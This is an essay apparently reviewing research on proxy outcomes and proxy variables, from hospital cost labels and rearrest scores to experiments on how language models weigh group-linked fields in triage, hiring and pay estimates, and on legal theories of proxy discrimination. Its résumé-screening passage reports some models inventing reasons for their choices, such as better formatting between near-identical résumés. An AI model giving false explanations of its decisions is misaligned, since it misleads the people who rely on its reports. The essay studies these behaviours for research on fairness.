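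The researchers and the maker then worked together, unpaid, on a better measure of health for future versions. Wider practice seems to have changed more slowly. In September 2026, Adebamowo and colleagues wrote that ethical review of health data research still concentrated on privacy, consent, bias and fairness, and that reviewers seldom asked directly whether a study had the right target. They want investigators to justify the target before anyone computes a fairness metric, because a metric can only compare how groups fare under the target already chosen. They offer ten questions for reviewers to paste into their forms, and would reserve a full review for studies that make claims about matters such as equity or clinical use.

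### How extra information can make a prediction worse

Changing the label isn't always possible. American judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Like COMPAS, these scores predict rearrest rather than reoffending, because nobody has a record of reoffending itself.

Designers also tend to give a model every input they can find, assuming that useless ones will do no harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person from the heavily policed one has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an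 arrest. That person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict rearrest gives them a higher risk score even though they are less likely to reoffend.

They put this into a small model, in which every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × offending + noise

The same equation applies in two periods. A person's offending in the two periods has a correlation of 0.4, the level of policing stays the same, and in the simplest version policing is unrelated to offending. The constant level of policing then contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the correlation between past and future arrests, and persistent offending contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, for a total of 0.224. So about 70 percent of the correlation comes from the level of policing where the person lives.

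A regression on past arrests alone predicts future arrests as 0.224 × past arrests. If the designer adds the neighbourhood, the best prediction becomes 0.076 × past arrests + 0.370 × policing. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each prediction.

| Prediction | Error on rearrest | Error on reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is average | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests only | 0.975 | 0.989 |
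| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.914 | 1.068 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes a model that was slightly useful for predicting reoffending worse than treating everybody as average. It still looks like a clear improvement when the model is tested on rearrest, the only outcome a court could check.

The neighbourhood is still useful information. A regression trained on true offending would predict 0.190 × past arrests − 0.076 × policing, with an error of 0.985. Policing gets a negative weight because it accounts for part of the arrest record. If two people both have past arrests one standard deviation above average, but policing is one standard deviation above average for the first and one below for the second, the best predictions of their offending are 0.11 and 0.27. The model trained on rearrest puts them in the wrong order, with scores of 0.45 and −0.29.

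Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for models that are linear in the extra input. If that input's relations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome. In the example, with past arrests held fixed, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with rearrest and −0.064 with reoffending. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra inputs do no harm, and the usual advice holds.

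Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary to make the input harmful. In this linear model, leaving the neighbourhood out helps whenever its covariance with reoffending is less than half its covariance with rearrest. This condition holds until the correlation between policing and offending reaches about 0.38. Someone who thinks police mostly go where the crime is could believe the correlation is higher, and would then have a sound reason to keep the neighbourhood in.

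There is reasonable evidence that arrests and fines depend on policing as well as behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets. Arrests can also influence where police go next, which worsens the problem over time. Neither study gives the correlation that a designer would need.

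The researchers had this problem with real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They knew who was arrested again but had to simulate who reoffended. The model without location did better when they assumed that, at the same age and with the same number of arrests, people from heavily policed areas offended less, and the model with location did better when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. No one can tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

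Health data allow a better test because they include later illness. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of the number of places available. So a hospital that can only train a model to predict cost can still improve its selection of patients by excluding past costs and demographic data from the inputs.

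Dropping an input discards information that the ideal model would have used with a different weight. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, keep the input and model how the proxy comes about. Their main example uses diagnosis as the proxy for diabetes. An estimated 29 percent of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. If 10 percent of both groups had the disease, 7.1 percent of the uninsured and 8.4 percent of the insured would have a diagnosis, so a model trained on diagnoses would wrongly predict a lower risk of diabetes for the uninsured.

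Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and based the size of the difference on published research. They could check their results because the survey they used had also measured blood sugar. Their predictions closely matched the true rate of diabetes among both insured and uninsured people. An ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated the risk, especially for the uninsured, and including insurance status as an input made it less accurate.

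Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated arrests, where it predicted better than both regressions and almost as well as a model trained on true offending. But they had given it nearly correct values for how offending relates to policing and to arrests. Blood tests provide those values for diabetes, but there is no equivalent for crime. They conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about crime.

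### Five sources of error in a label

A label can differ from its target for reasons other than measuring the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of what they call *target variable bias*. The examples below are theirs or extend theirs.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the target. | An employer who wants to predict job performance trains a model on managers' reviews. |
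| Intervention effects | Earlier decisions changed the outcomes. | A school tutors struggling pupils, they pass, and the model rates similar pupils as safe. |
| Selective labels | Earlier decisions determined whose outcomes anyone recorded. | A child welfare agency observes foster care placements only in cases it chose to investigate. |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions left some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the data. | Courts denied bail more often to some groups, and models predict rearrest less well for them. |
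| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. | A doctor admits a patient after seeing a heart trace that isn't on file, and the same heart problem raises the patient's risk of death. |

Replacing cost with illness deals with outcome measurement error. The other four problems arise when decisions affect the outcome or determine who has a recorded one, and they can persist even if the label measures the right quantity. Suppose the clinic assesses every patient's need perfectly at the end of the year. It phoned A, whose need was 8, and the call helped reduce that need to 5. A model trained on these assessments predicts a need of 5 for patients like A and ranks them below patients like B, whom the call didn't help and whose need is still 6. The clinic has no record of how sick A would have been without the call, which is what it wanted to predict.

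### The reply that every label involves a choice

Tal argues that this problem is close to universal in medicine. His main example is a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network was good at predicting who would die. Another program, trained on the same data, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said the likely reason was that they knew asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the model would have given patients with asthma lower priority.

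The deaths were counted accurately, and death was a sensible outcome to choose. But the doctors needed to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and the records showed who died under the care they actually got. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. Better record-keeping can't remove it, because the outcome that doctors care about never occurred. Observing it would have required withholding intensive care from people with asthma.

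The same reply applies, less dramatically, to the count of chronic conditions, the label that worked so well for Obermeyer and colleagues. The count includes only diagnosed conditions, and people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness. If that was true of Black patients in the data, the count understated their need too, and the 84 percent improvement was measured against a standard with some of the same bias. The laboratory results are a useful check, but they exist only for patients who were tested. The count also treats all conditions as equally important. Finally, the study relied on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, which could be wrong for someone too ill for extra appointments to help.

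Cost is still a worse label than illness. Tal compares the situation to measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore judge each clock by estimating how far it departs from this ideal, and they include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants designers of medical models to report accuracy in the same way, against the outcome that doctors want to know as well as the labels.

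## The view that models over-read whatever is easy to read

Some researchers doubt that models weight each cue by how well it predicts the outcome in their training data, as the two previous views assume. They argue that models use a cue partly because it is easy to pick up, and so rely on it more than its predictive value justifies. In the clinic's files, last year's spending is a single number in the same place for every patient, while the evidence about symptoms may be spread over pages of notes. A model might rely on spending even if the notes, read properly, would predict the outcome better.

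If this view is right, better labels won't be enough. The clinic could train its model on true need, and the model could still give too much weight to spending. Completing the symptom records might not help either, if the extra notes were hard for the model to use.

### Shortcuts in image recognition

The idea comes mainly from research on image recognition, where Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term *shortcut learning* in 2020. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives texture as an example. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mostly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network could mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because both have wrinkled skin.

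Some of the most extreme results come from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used datasets with fifty features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature could separate the two classes with a single straight cut, while each of the others needed four. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 features made no difference. When Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature could predict at most 95 percent of the labels, the networks kept using it, although every other feature was still perfect. The researchers designed these datasets to bring out the effect, and they only conjecture that it occurs more widely.

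Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often it points to the right label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it. When two features overlap, even an ideal statistician would make some use of the less predictive one, so they subtract that amount:

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the optimal classifier's reliance on it

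In one experiment the better feature was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more, while linear models showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues also found this bias in theory. They derived an approximation for a very wide network with one nonlinear layer, in which the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of signal strength and separation between the classes. Features that are right 90 and 85 percent of the time have separations of 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would become more sensitive to the shortcut once its signal was about 24 percent stronger, though only by a tiny amount at that point.

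The researchers found a similar bias with more natural images. Networks classifying birds relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. When they removed the background's colour or covered parts of it, the networks did better on birds in misleading surroundings.

The result for linear models limits the scope of this view. A hospital risk score fitted by ordinary regression should largely avoid this problem. Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to separate how easy a cue is to read from how well it predicts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right answer, so a cue may look easy to read partly because it predicts well. Models can also treat groups unequally without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that a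 preference for simple patterns can widen performance gaps even when the data are balanced, if one group's data are more complex for the model.

### A test with a known right answer

Language models usually haven't been trained for the specific decision they are asked to make. They read a description of each person in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples. Wu and Xiao tested whether such models also rely on some fields more than the evidence supports.

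Each prompt in their main experiment describes two simulated patients using six, twelve or eighteen numbers with clinical names, and asks the model which patient to prioritise. Two thirds of the fields always affect true risk. The rest are group-linked, which means their values tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The researchers control how much of the variance in risk these group-linked fields account for, from none to about a third.

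They then replace one patient's group-linked values with those the same patient would have had in the other group, keeping everything else the same. Reliance is the resulting change in the probability that the model picks that patient, averaged over 99 pairs and both orders of presentation. They compare it with the rule that generated the risk, which gives the choices of someone with full information, and with a Bayesian linear regression that learns from the same eighty example patients and risk scores that the language model sees.

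The models were Qwen3.7-max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first test the group-linked fields added nothing to risk, so the right amount of reliance was zero. With twelve fields and no examples, all four models had a reliance of about 20 to 23 points. This was understandable because the instructions stated that higher values meant greater severity, so the researchers dropped that statement and supplied the eighty examples. The regression's average reliance was zero, while Sonnet's was 21 points, DeepSeek's 24, Qwen's 25 and GPT's 29.

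The regression has an advantage, since the weighted-sum form of risk and the noise level of the scores are built into it. Still, eighty examples should be enough for a language model to learn which fields matter, even if it might reasonably start by treating anything with a clinical name as relevant. If the fields are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, a regression can estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.06, and the weights of the fields that matter are several times as large.

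Next, the researchers made the group-linked fields predictive, in steps. The table shows the average of two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, in percentage points.

| Predictive value of the group-linked fields | Regression's reliance | GPT's reliance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Low | 4.0 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Medium | 13.1 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| High | 23.2 | 28.0 | 4.8 |

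If GPT had adjusted as much as the regression, a line through these points would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.28 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.53). For the other three models, the pooled slope was 0.05, so their reliance rose by about 1 point while the regression's rose by 23. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the regression's was zero and 21 points when the regression's was 23. An auditor who saw only DeepSeek's two figures would miss that it was badly wrong in the first case and nearly right in the second.

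The models relied on these fields about equally whether the fields were worthless or valuable. That reliance was far too high when the fields were worthless but close to correct when they were valuable, so "over-reading" describes only the first case.

### Scales, names and examples

The most direct evidence that readability matters comes from changing how the fields' values were labelled. Wu and Xiao sorted the values of each group-linked field into four bands. One version of the prompt labelled the bands level 1 to level 4, and the other used arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions carried the same information, none of it relevant to risk, and each included eighty examples.

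| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. A model that treats a higher level as a sign of greater need will favour whichever group has the higher levels, even if it has no information about the groups. Area deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers are real examples of such levels.

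Order explains only part of the reliance. Sonnet's reliance on the original numbers was 21 points, so sorting them into four ordered bands reduced it more than the switch from levels to codes did. Qwen's reliance was still 10 points with meaningless codes.

The names of the fields mattered too. When the same numbers were labelled with neighbourhood and occupation terms instead of biomarkers, and the models saw no examples, reliance on them fell by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The models might have learned in training to be cautious about fields connected with social groups. They might also have taken the names at their ordinary meaning, because one was "community health index", and a high score on that suggests less need. When the fields did predict risk, the new names made Sonnet rely on them 10 to 12 points too little.

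Sonnet's reliance on the fields with social names rose from −1 point without examples to 19 points with them. It was still 16 points when the researchers built the examples so that each group-linked field had exactly zero correlation with risk. Examples are supposed to show the model which fields matter, but these seem to have led it to treat every field as relevant.

Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because in one setting with twelve fields, reliance on group-linked fields varied by 17 points between models while accuracy varied by about 2. Sonnet's reliance fell to exactly zero when the prompt gave the scoring rule and its weights. Without the rule, Sonnet did not use these fields only as tie-breakers. In a separate test with six fields and no examples, it relied on them almost as much for clearly different patients (29 points) as for near ties (31 points).

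### Real hospital records

Wu and Xiao also used records of American diabetes patients from 1999 to 2008. Sonnet had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The researchers used nine clinical fields to fit a rule to actual readmissions within thirty days. The rule was weak, and given one patient who returned and one who didn't, it would rank the one who returned higher only 60 percent of the time. The group-linked fields were the patient's payer, such as a private insurer or Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes), and the patient's route into hospital. The rule used neither. The researchers used race, which Sonnet never saw, to work out what these two fields might have been for a patient of another race.

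Switching the two fields had almost no effect. Across 1,200 pairs, Sonnet's choices moved by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The switch changed the values for only 379 of those patients, but even among them the effect was 0.5 points. This fits the idea that models over-read scales, since neither field has a natural order.

A second test is evidence against this view. The researchers gave Medicaid a real weight in the rule, updated the examples to match, and changed one patient's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid. Sonnet became 40.3 points more likely to choose that patient, whereas someone with full information would have become 10.4 points more likely. Payer names have no natural order, so ordered labels can't explain this result. Perhaps Sonnet already associated Medicaid with poverty or poor health and added that to what the examples showed, but the experiment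 did not test this.

The evidence has other limits. The hospital tests cover one model and one dataset, and the tests of names use one set of names. GPT's reliance on the ordered levels varied from 4 points in one run to 11 in the other. DeepSeek's choices often depended on which patient came first. Counting only the pairs where order made no difference reduced its reliance with eighty examples from 24 points to 3, though those pairs are a selected set of easier decisions. The tests also included no people. If doctors also read too much into a rising scale, the display is partly at fault.

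### What a changed decision can prove

People who see reliance on proxies as sound inference have a good reply to most other studies of language models, which is that a changed decision alone doesn't prove an error, because the field that changed may be real evidence. A model that responds to a field could be giving it too much weight, too little or the right amount. Wu and Xiao make the same point, and they use references for that reason.

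The reply has some force against *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), which had language models play a professor deciding which of two researchers should receive a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV. The requests differed only in the researchers' countries, one in the Global North and one in the Global South. The study used pairs because the models had approved every request in a pilot that presented them one at a time.

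| Model | Chose the Global South researcher | Estimate for countries with equal income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models apparently used a country's income as a proxy for the researcher's need. When the Global South country was ten times richer, the odds that they chose its researcher were nine to ten times lower. They almost always picked researchers from Ethiopia and Rwanda and rarely picked those from Qatar. AlDahoul and colleagues accept that this can be a defensible way to break a tie. National income is weak evidence of whether one person can get an article, but if a model has to choose and has no other evidence, even a slight difference in likely need justifies making the same choice every time. The high selection rates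 therefore don't show that the models overestimated how much a country's income reveals about a researcher's need.

The two small models favoured the Global North, and income had little effect on their choices. Their explanations often cited strong academic traditions or established networks, which are not evidence of need. Llama also chose whichever researcher came first about 75 percent of the time. Claude declined to choose in 3 percent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory.

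*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) let models abstain when choosing between two résumés. The study generated résumés for 186 real job advertisements, then made pairs with identical qualifications but different wording and different signals of race and gender. It counted abstaining as the right response to these pairs. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99 percent of the time, GPT-5 98 percent, GPT-4o mini 72 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 18 percent. Some models made up reasons for their choices, such as better formatting when the two résumés had much the same format.

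When the signals were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for Black women, models wrongly preferred White men in 14 percent of cases and other candidates in 24 percent on average. When they had to choose, they generally chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. GPT-5's choices were close to even. The gaps shrank or reversed for a job that required German. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training meant to remove older biases has overcorrected.

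These results give the over-reading view some support. Models generally abstained less when the signal was an award or a membership than when it was only a name, so cues that were easier to read had more influence. When one candidate was better qualified, errors affected all groups about equally, which suggests that the cues mattered mainly when the qualifications did not help the model choose. A follower of Phelps could still object that the researchers assumed race and gender to be uninformative and did not measure whether they were. But Phelps's theory assumes that employers expect less of women and Black workers, and explaining these choices would require quite different beliefs.

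### Studies that find little weight on group

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found much less. In the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated freelance software developers out of 10 for projects in France. The 172,800 pairings of developer and project covered every combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and other traits.

| Difference from a strong candidate | Change in rating |
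| --- | --- |
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

The last two effects are indistinguishable from zero, but the averages hide some differences. For men with Arabic names, the model was more lenient about missing experience and stricter about a weak reputation. It also gave more weight to gender, ethnicity and education when it ranked candidates side by side. These differences in standards were small, and the study covers a single model.

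The results may differ from those of the other studies partly because the profiles were so complete. A model that has a candidate's years of experience, skills and ratings is less likely to rely on the name. Even so, the model marked down candidates who charged less than the client offered, sometimes explaining that a low price might indicate limited experience, although the profile stated their experience. A search for over-reading that looked only at race and gender would miss this.

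The results for pay are different again. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older language models by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills were identical across versions. Every model's average salary estimates were between 1.0 and 2.8 percent higher for the male versions, whether it was playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

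The versions also differed in wording, which accounted for a good part of the gap. The women might be described as "empathetic" and the men as "decisive". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert.

These estimates may not be mistakes. If women with the same résumé do earn slightly less, a model that predicts pay should estimate less for them. The fault would then lie in the target, as in the previous section, because an employer setting an offer should want to know what the work is worth. Keita and colleagues also list earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, language models favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones. In another, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. A model can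 favour women when selecting candidates and men when estimating pay, so a claim that AI favours one group means little unless it specifies the task.

### Blank answers and risk labels

Homelessness services have to rank people using incomplete information. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) gave two small language models, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, real questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis. The models compared households in pairs, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking from most to least vulnerable.

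Each model ranked the households twice. The correlation between its two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek, depending on the type of household. Questions that people had left blank were among the strongest influences on the rankings. A blank can be informative, since someone may have a reason for refusing to discuss drug use. But the influential answers differed between runs, some that appeared in both raised a household's rank in one and lowered it in the other, and no group of households reliably gained. These reversals don't look like sound inference from the same file or a steady preference for easy cues. With agreement this low, much of the apparent influence of any single answer could be noise.

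A second experiment asked eight mostly larger models which household in each of ten published pairs should get scarce long-term housing. Given only a table of facts about each household, the models favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. Given only a label rating that risk as low, medium or high, they became highly consistent, and all but GPT-3.5 favoured the household at lower risk. Given both, nearly all moved towards the choices they had made from the label alone.

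This fits the view that a readable summary leads models to neglect details that are hard to weigh. But the label came from a statistical model of the outcome, so following it could also be sensible. Pokharel and colleagues note that members of the public reacted similarly in an earlier study.

### Biases that models form as they go

In the studies so far, the models could have picked up their associations in training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models form new ones from experience. It adapts a psychology experiment in which the player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, choosing each time between applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each hire, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success, whatever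 the group or the job.

The researchers measured how strongly hiring sorted groups into separate types of job, on a scale from 0 (every group spread evenly over four types) to 2 (each group confined to a single type). Random hiring scores about 0.25, because small numbers come out uneven by chance. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of each family averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models scored worse than their predecessors, although they tend to do better on a standard test of social bias.

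No group was usually favoured. The pattern differed about as much between runs as between human players, so the models were probably not acting on associations with the names. The likely cause is too little exploration. If the first Tufa doctor does well, a model hires another Tufa doctor next and never learns that a Weki would have done equally well. This is the selective labels problem again, and here the model's own choices create it.

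However, the models did not fail at their assigned task. Everyone had an equal chance of success, so any way of hiring would lead to about 36 successes in 40, and sorting the groups into separate jobs did not lower that number. It would have done so if the groups really differed and the early hires had been misleading. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only slightly, and making their answers more random had little effect on most models. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal was the most reliable remedy.

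## The view that some proxies should be barred even when they predict well

Some lawyers and philosophers hold that a proxy's predictive value doesn't settle whether an institution may use it to decide someone's case. They would object to a bank's model turning people down because of their postcode, even if the model predicted the right outcome, loan repayment, and gave every field exactly the weight the evidence supports. None of the objections so far would apply to such a model.

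Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that the law already restricts the use of race and sex, even though they help to predict who will repay a loan or succeed in a job. An employer like the one in Phelps's theory, who uses skin color to save the cost of finding out more, would be breaking American law today even if the inference were sound. It is harder to decide what to do about data fields linked to group membership, which can carry much of the same information.

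### When a field counts as a stand-in

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose a statistical test in which a field is a proxy for a protected attribute if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that attribute. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives an invented example in which a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both fields lose all their predictive power, so they were proxies for divorce.

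Hellman objects that this test misses postcodes. A postcode usually still predicts repayment among people of the same race, because it also tracks income and wealth. She once proposed asking instead whether a history of discrimination explains the correlation. That test covers postcodes but probably misses another of her cases, in which an insurer barred from using genetic information looks at who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. People would join such a group even in a society that had never treated them unjustly.

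Under American constitutional law, the test is intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs, when about 98 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of that effect. By that standard, machine-learning models almost never use proxies, since hardly anyone instructs a model to find a substitute for race.

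Hellman thinks all of these accounts describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that facts about language can't settle which is correct. People want to know when to treat a field *as if it were* the protected attribute. An institution needs a much stronger justification for using a field that should be treated this way, but it might have one, so her position is weaker than an outright ban.

Hellman argues that whether using a proxy counts as race or sex discrimination depends on two further disputes. One is whether discrimination requires a person to treat race as a reason, or only that race be among the causes of the decision. The other is why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman thinks causes are enough, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is likely to demean them. On her view, using a data field therefore counts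 as discrimination if race or sex helps cause the decision through that field and using it expresses something similarly demeaning.

Under this test, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because rejecting them expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Postcodes in lending are harder to classify, but Hellman leans towards counting them as a proxy for race because people associate them with lenders' history of refusing to lend in Black neighbourhoods. A university that favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the policy to admit more Black students.

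Hellman offers these verdicts as illustrations and doesn't defend the premises behind them. The test works best for data fields whose meaning everybody knows. A combination of four hundred shopping habits might track race more closely than a postcode does and yet mean nothing to anyone. It's unclear why that lack of meaning should make using the combination easier to justify.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

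If the bank removes race from its data, and race had helped to predict repayment, the model makes new errors. Any field that correlates with race can reduce those errors, so training gives that field more weight. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, by Banks, Charles and colleagues, mentions the shops people use, where they bank and the census tracts where they live. Many such fields together can recover most of the information the bank deleted, even though each recovers little by itself.

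In a simple example of how quickly this happens, two groups of equal size differ by 10 points in their average repayment score. Each remaining field is a yes-or-no fact true of 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The fields are unrelated to each other within each group, and are related to repayment only through group membership. The last column gives the gap a linear regression would predict between the groups.

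| Number of fields | How often they identify a person's group | Predicted gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.7 |
| 25 | 85% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 98% | 8.1 |

If the data included race, the predicted gap would be the full 10 points. Fields in real data overlap, so a model would need more of them, but lenders and employers often have hundreds. A more flexible model would also recover more from the same fields.

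Barring fields one at a time does little. If a regulator prohibits one of the 25 fields, the predicted gap narrows only from 5.1 points to 5.0, because nearly all of that field's weight shifts to the other 24. Barring everything linked to race isn't practical, since that would remove income, debt and credit history. Someone has to decide which fields an institution may use, or judge the model as a whole.

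### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. These included a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment, Upstart's lending model, and COMPAS.

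They list seven flaws. Two of them, labels that differ from the target and unequal error rates between groups, are familiar from the debates over using cost and arrests as proxies. Another is that an accurate prediction may not identify a useful decision. A student might be likely to drop out because they plan to move to another city, and tutoring won't change that. Models also work less well in places unlike those they were trained on. One American pretrial tool is in use in some places where the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so courts there detain too many people. The remaining flaws are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that people can't effectively contest a decision, and that they learn to game the score.

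Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise before anyone uses them. They suggest alternatives such as simple published rules or lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Unlike Hellman's argument, this one holds that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise. It would largely not apply to a system that did deliver them, whereas Hellman's objection to marking down Wellesley graduates would apply even to a perfect predictor. The evidence is partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for a life insurance tool, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They also accept that human judgement is noisy and biased and that simple rules can be crude, so showing that a model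 has flaws doesn't show that the alternative has fewer. Still, their case for moving the burden of proof is reasonable where the stakes are high and people can't go elsewhere, as in a criminal court.

### Comparing rival models

Fagan would let institutions use proxies but make them choose the model that relies on them least. They would minimise *proxy power*, the share of variation in the outcome that a protected attribute explains indirectly, through the model's fields. It combines how strongly each field correlates with the attribute and how much the field matters to the prediction. In his example, two lending models are equally accurate, but race indirectly explains 8 percent of the variation in repayment in one and 5 percent in the other, so the lender should use the second. If differences are too small to measure reliably, Fagan suggests a cap, perhaps 5 percent, below which courts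 would ignore them.

He also suggests a shortcut, adding race to the model to see how much more of the variation in repayment it explains. This can give exactly the wrong answer. In his divorce example, adding marital status would explain nothing more, because the surname and account fields already carry all of its information. The shortcut would therefore pass both fields, even though they are perfect stand-ins for marital status.

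Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, would test a model's decisions instead of its fields. He would presume discrimination if the *mutual information* between the decisions and a protected attribute, meaning how much we learn about one by knowing the other, exceeded a legal threshold. This avoids having to blame a particular field, but the threshold would be hard to set. If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another of the same size, each decision provides only about 0.03 of the one bit of information needed to identify a person's group. Yet the ratio of the two approval rates is 67 percent, well below the 80 percent used as a warning sign in American employment guidelines. The measure also can't distinguish a model that has inferred race from other data from one that accurately predicts an outcome that really differs between groups.

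### The law in late 2026

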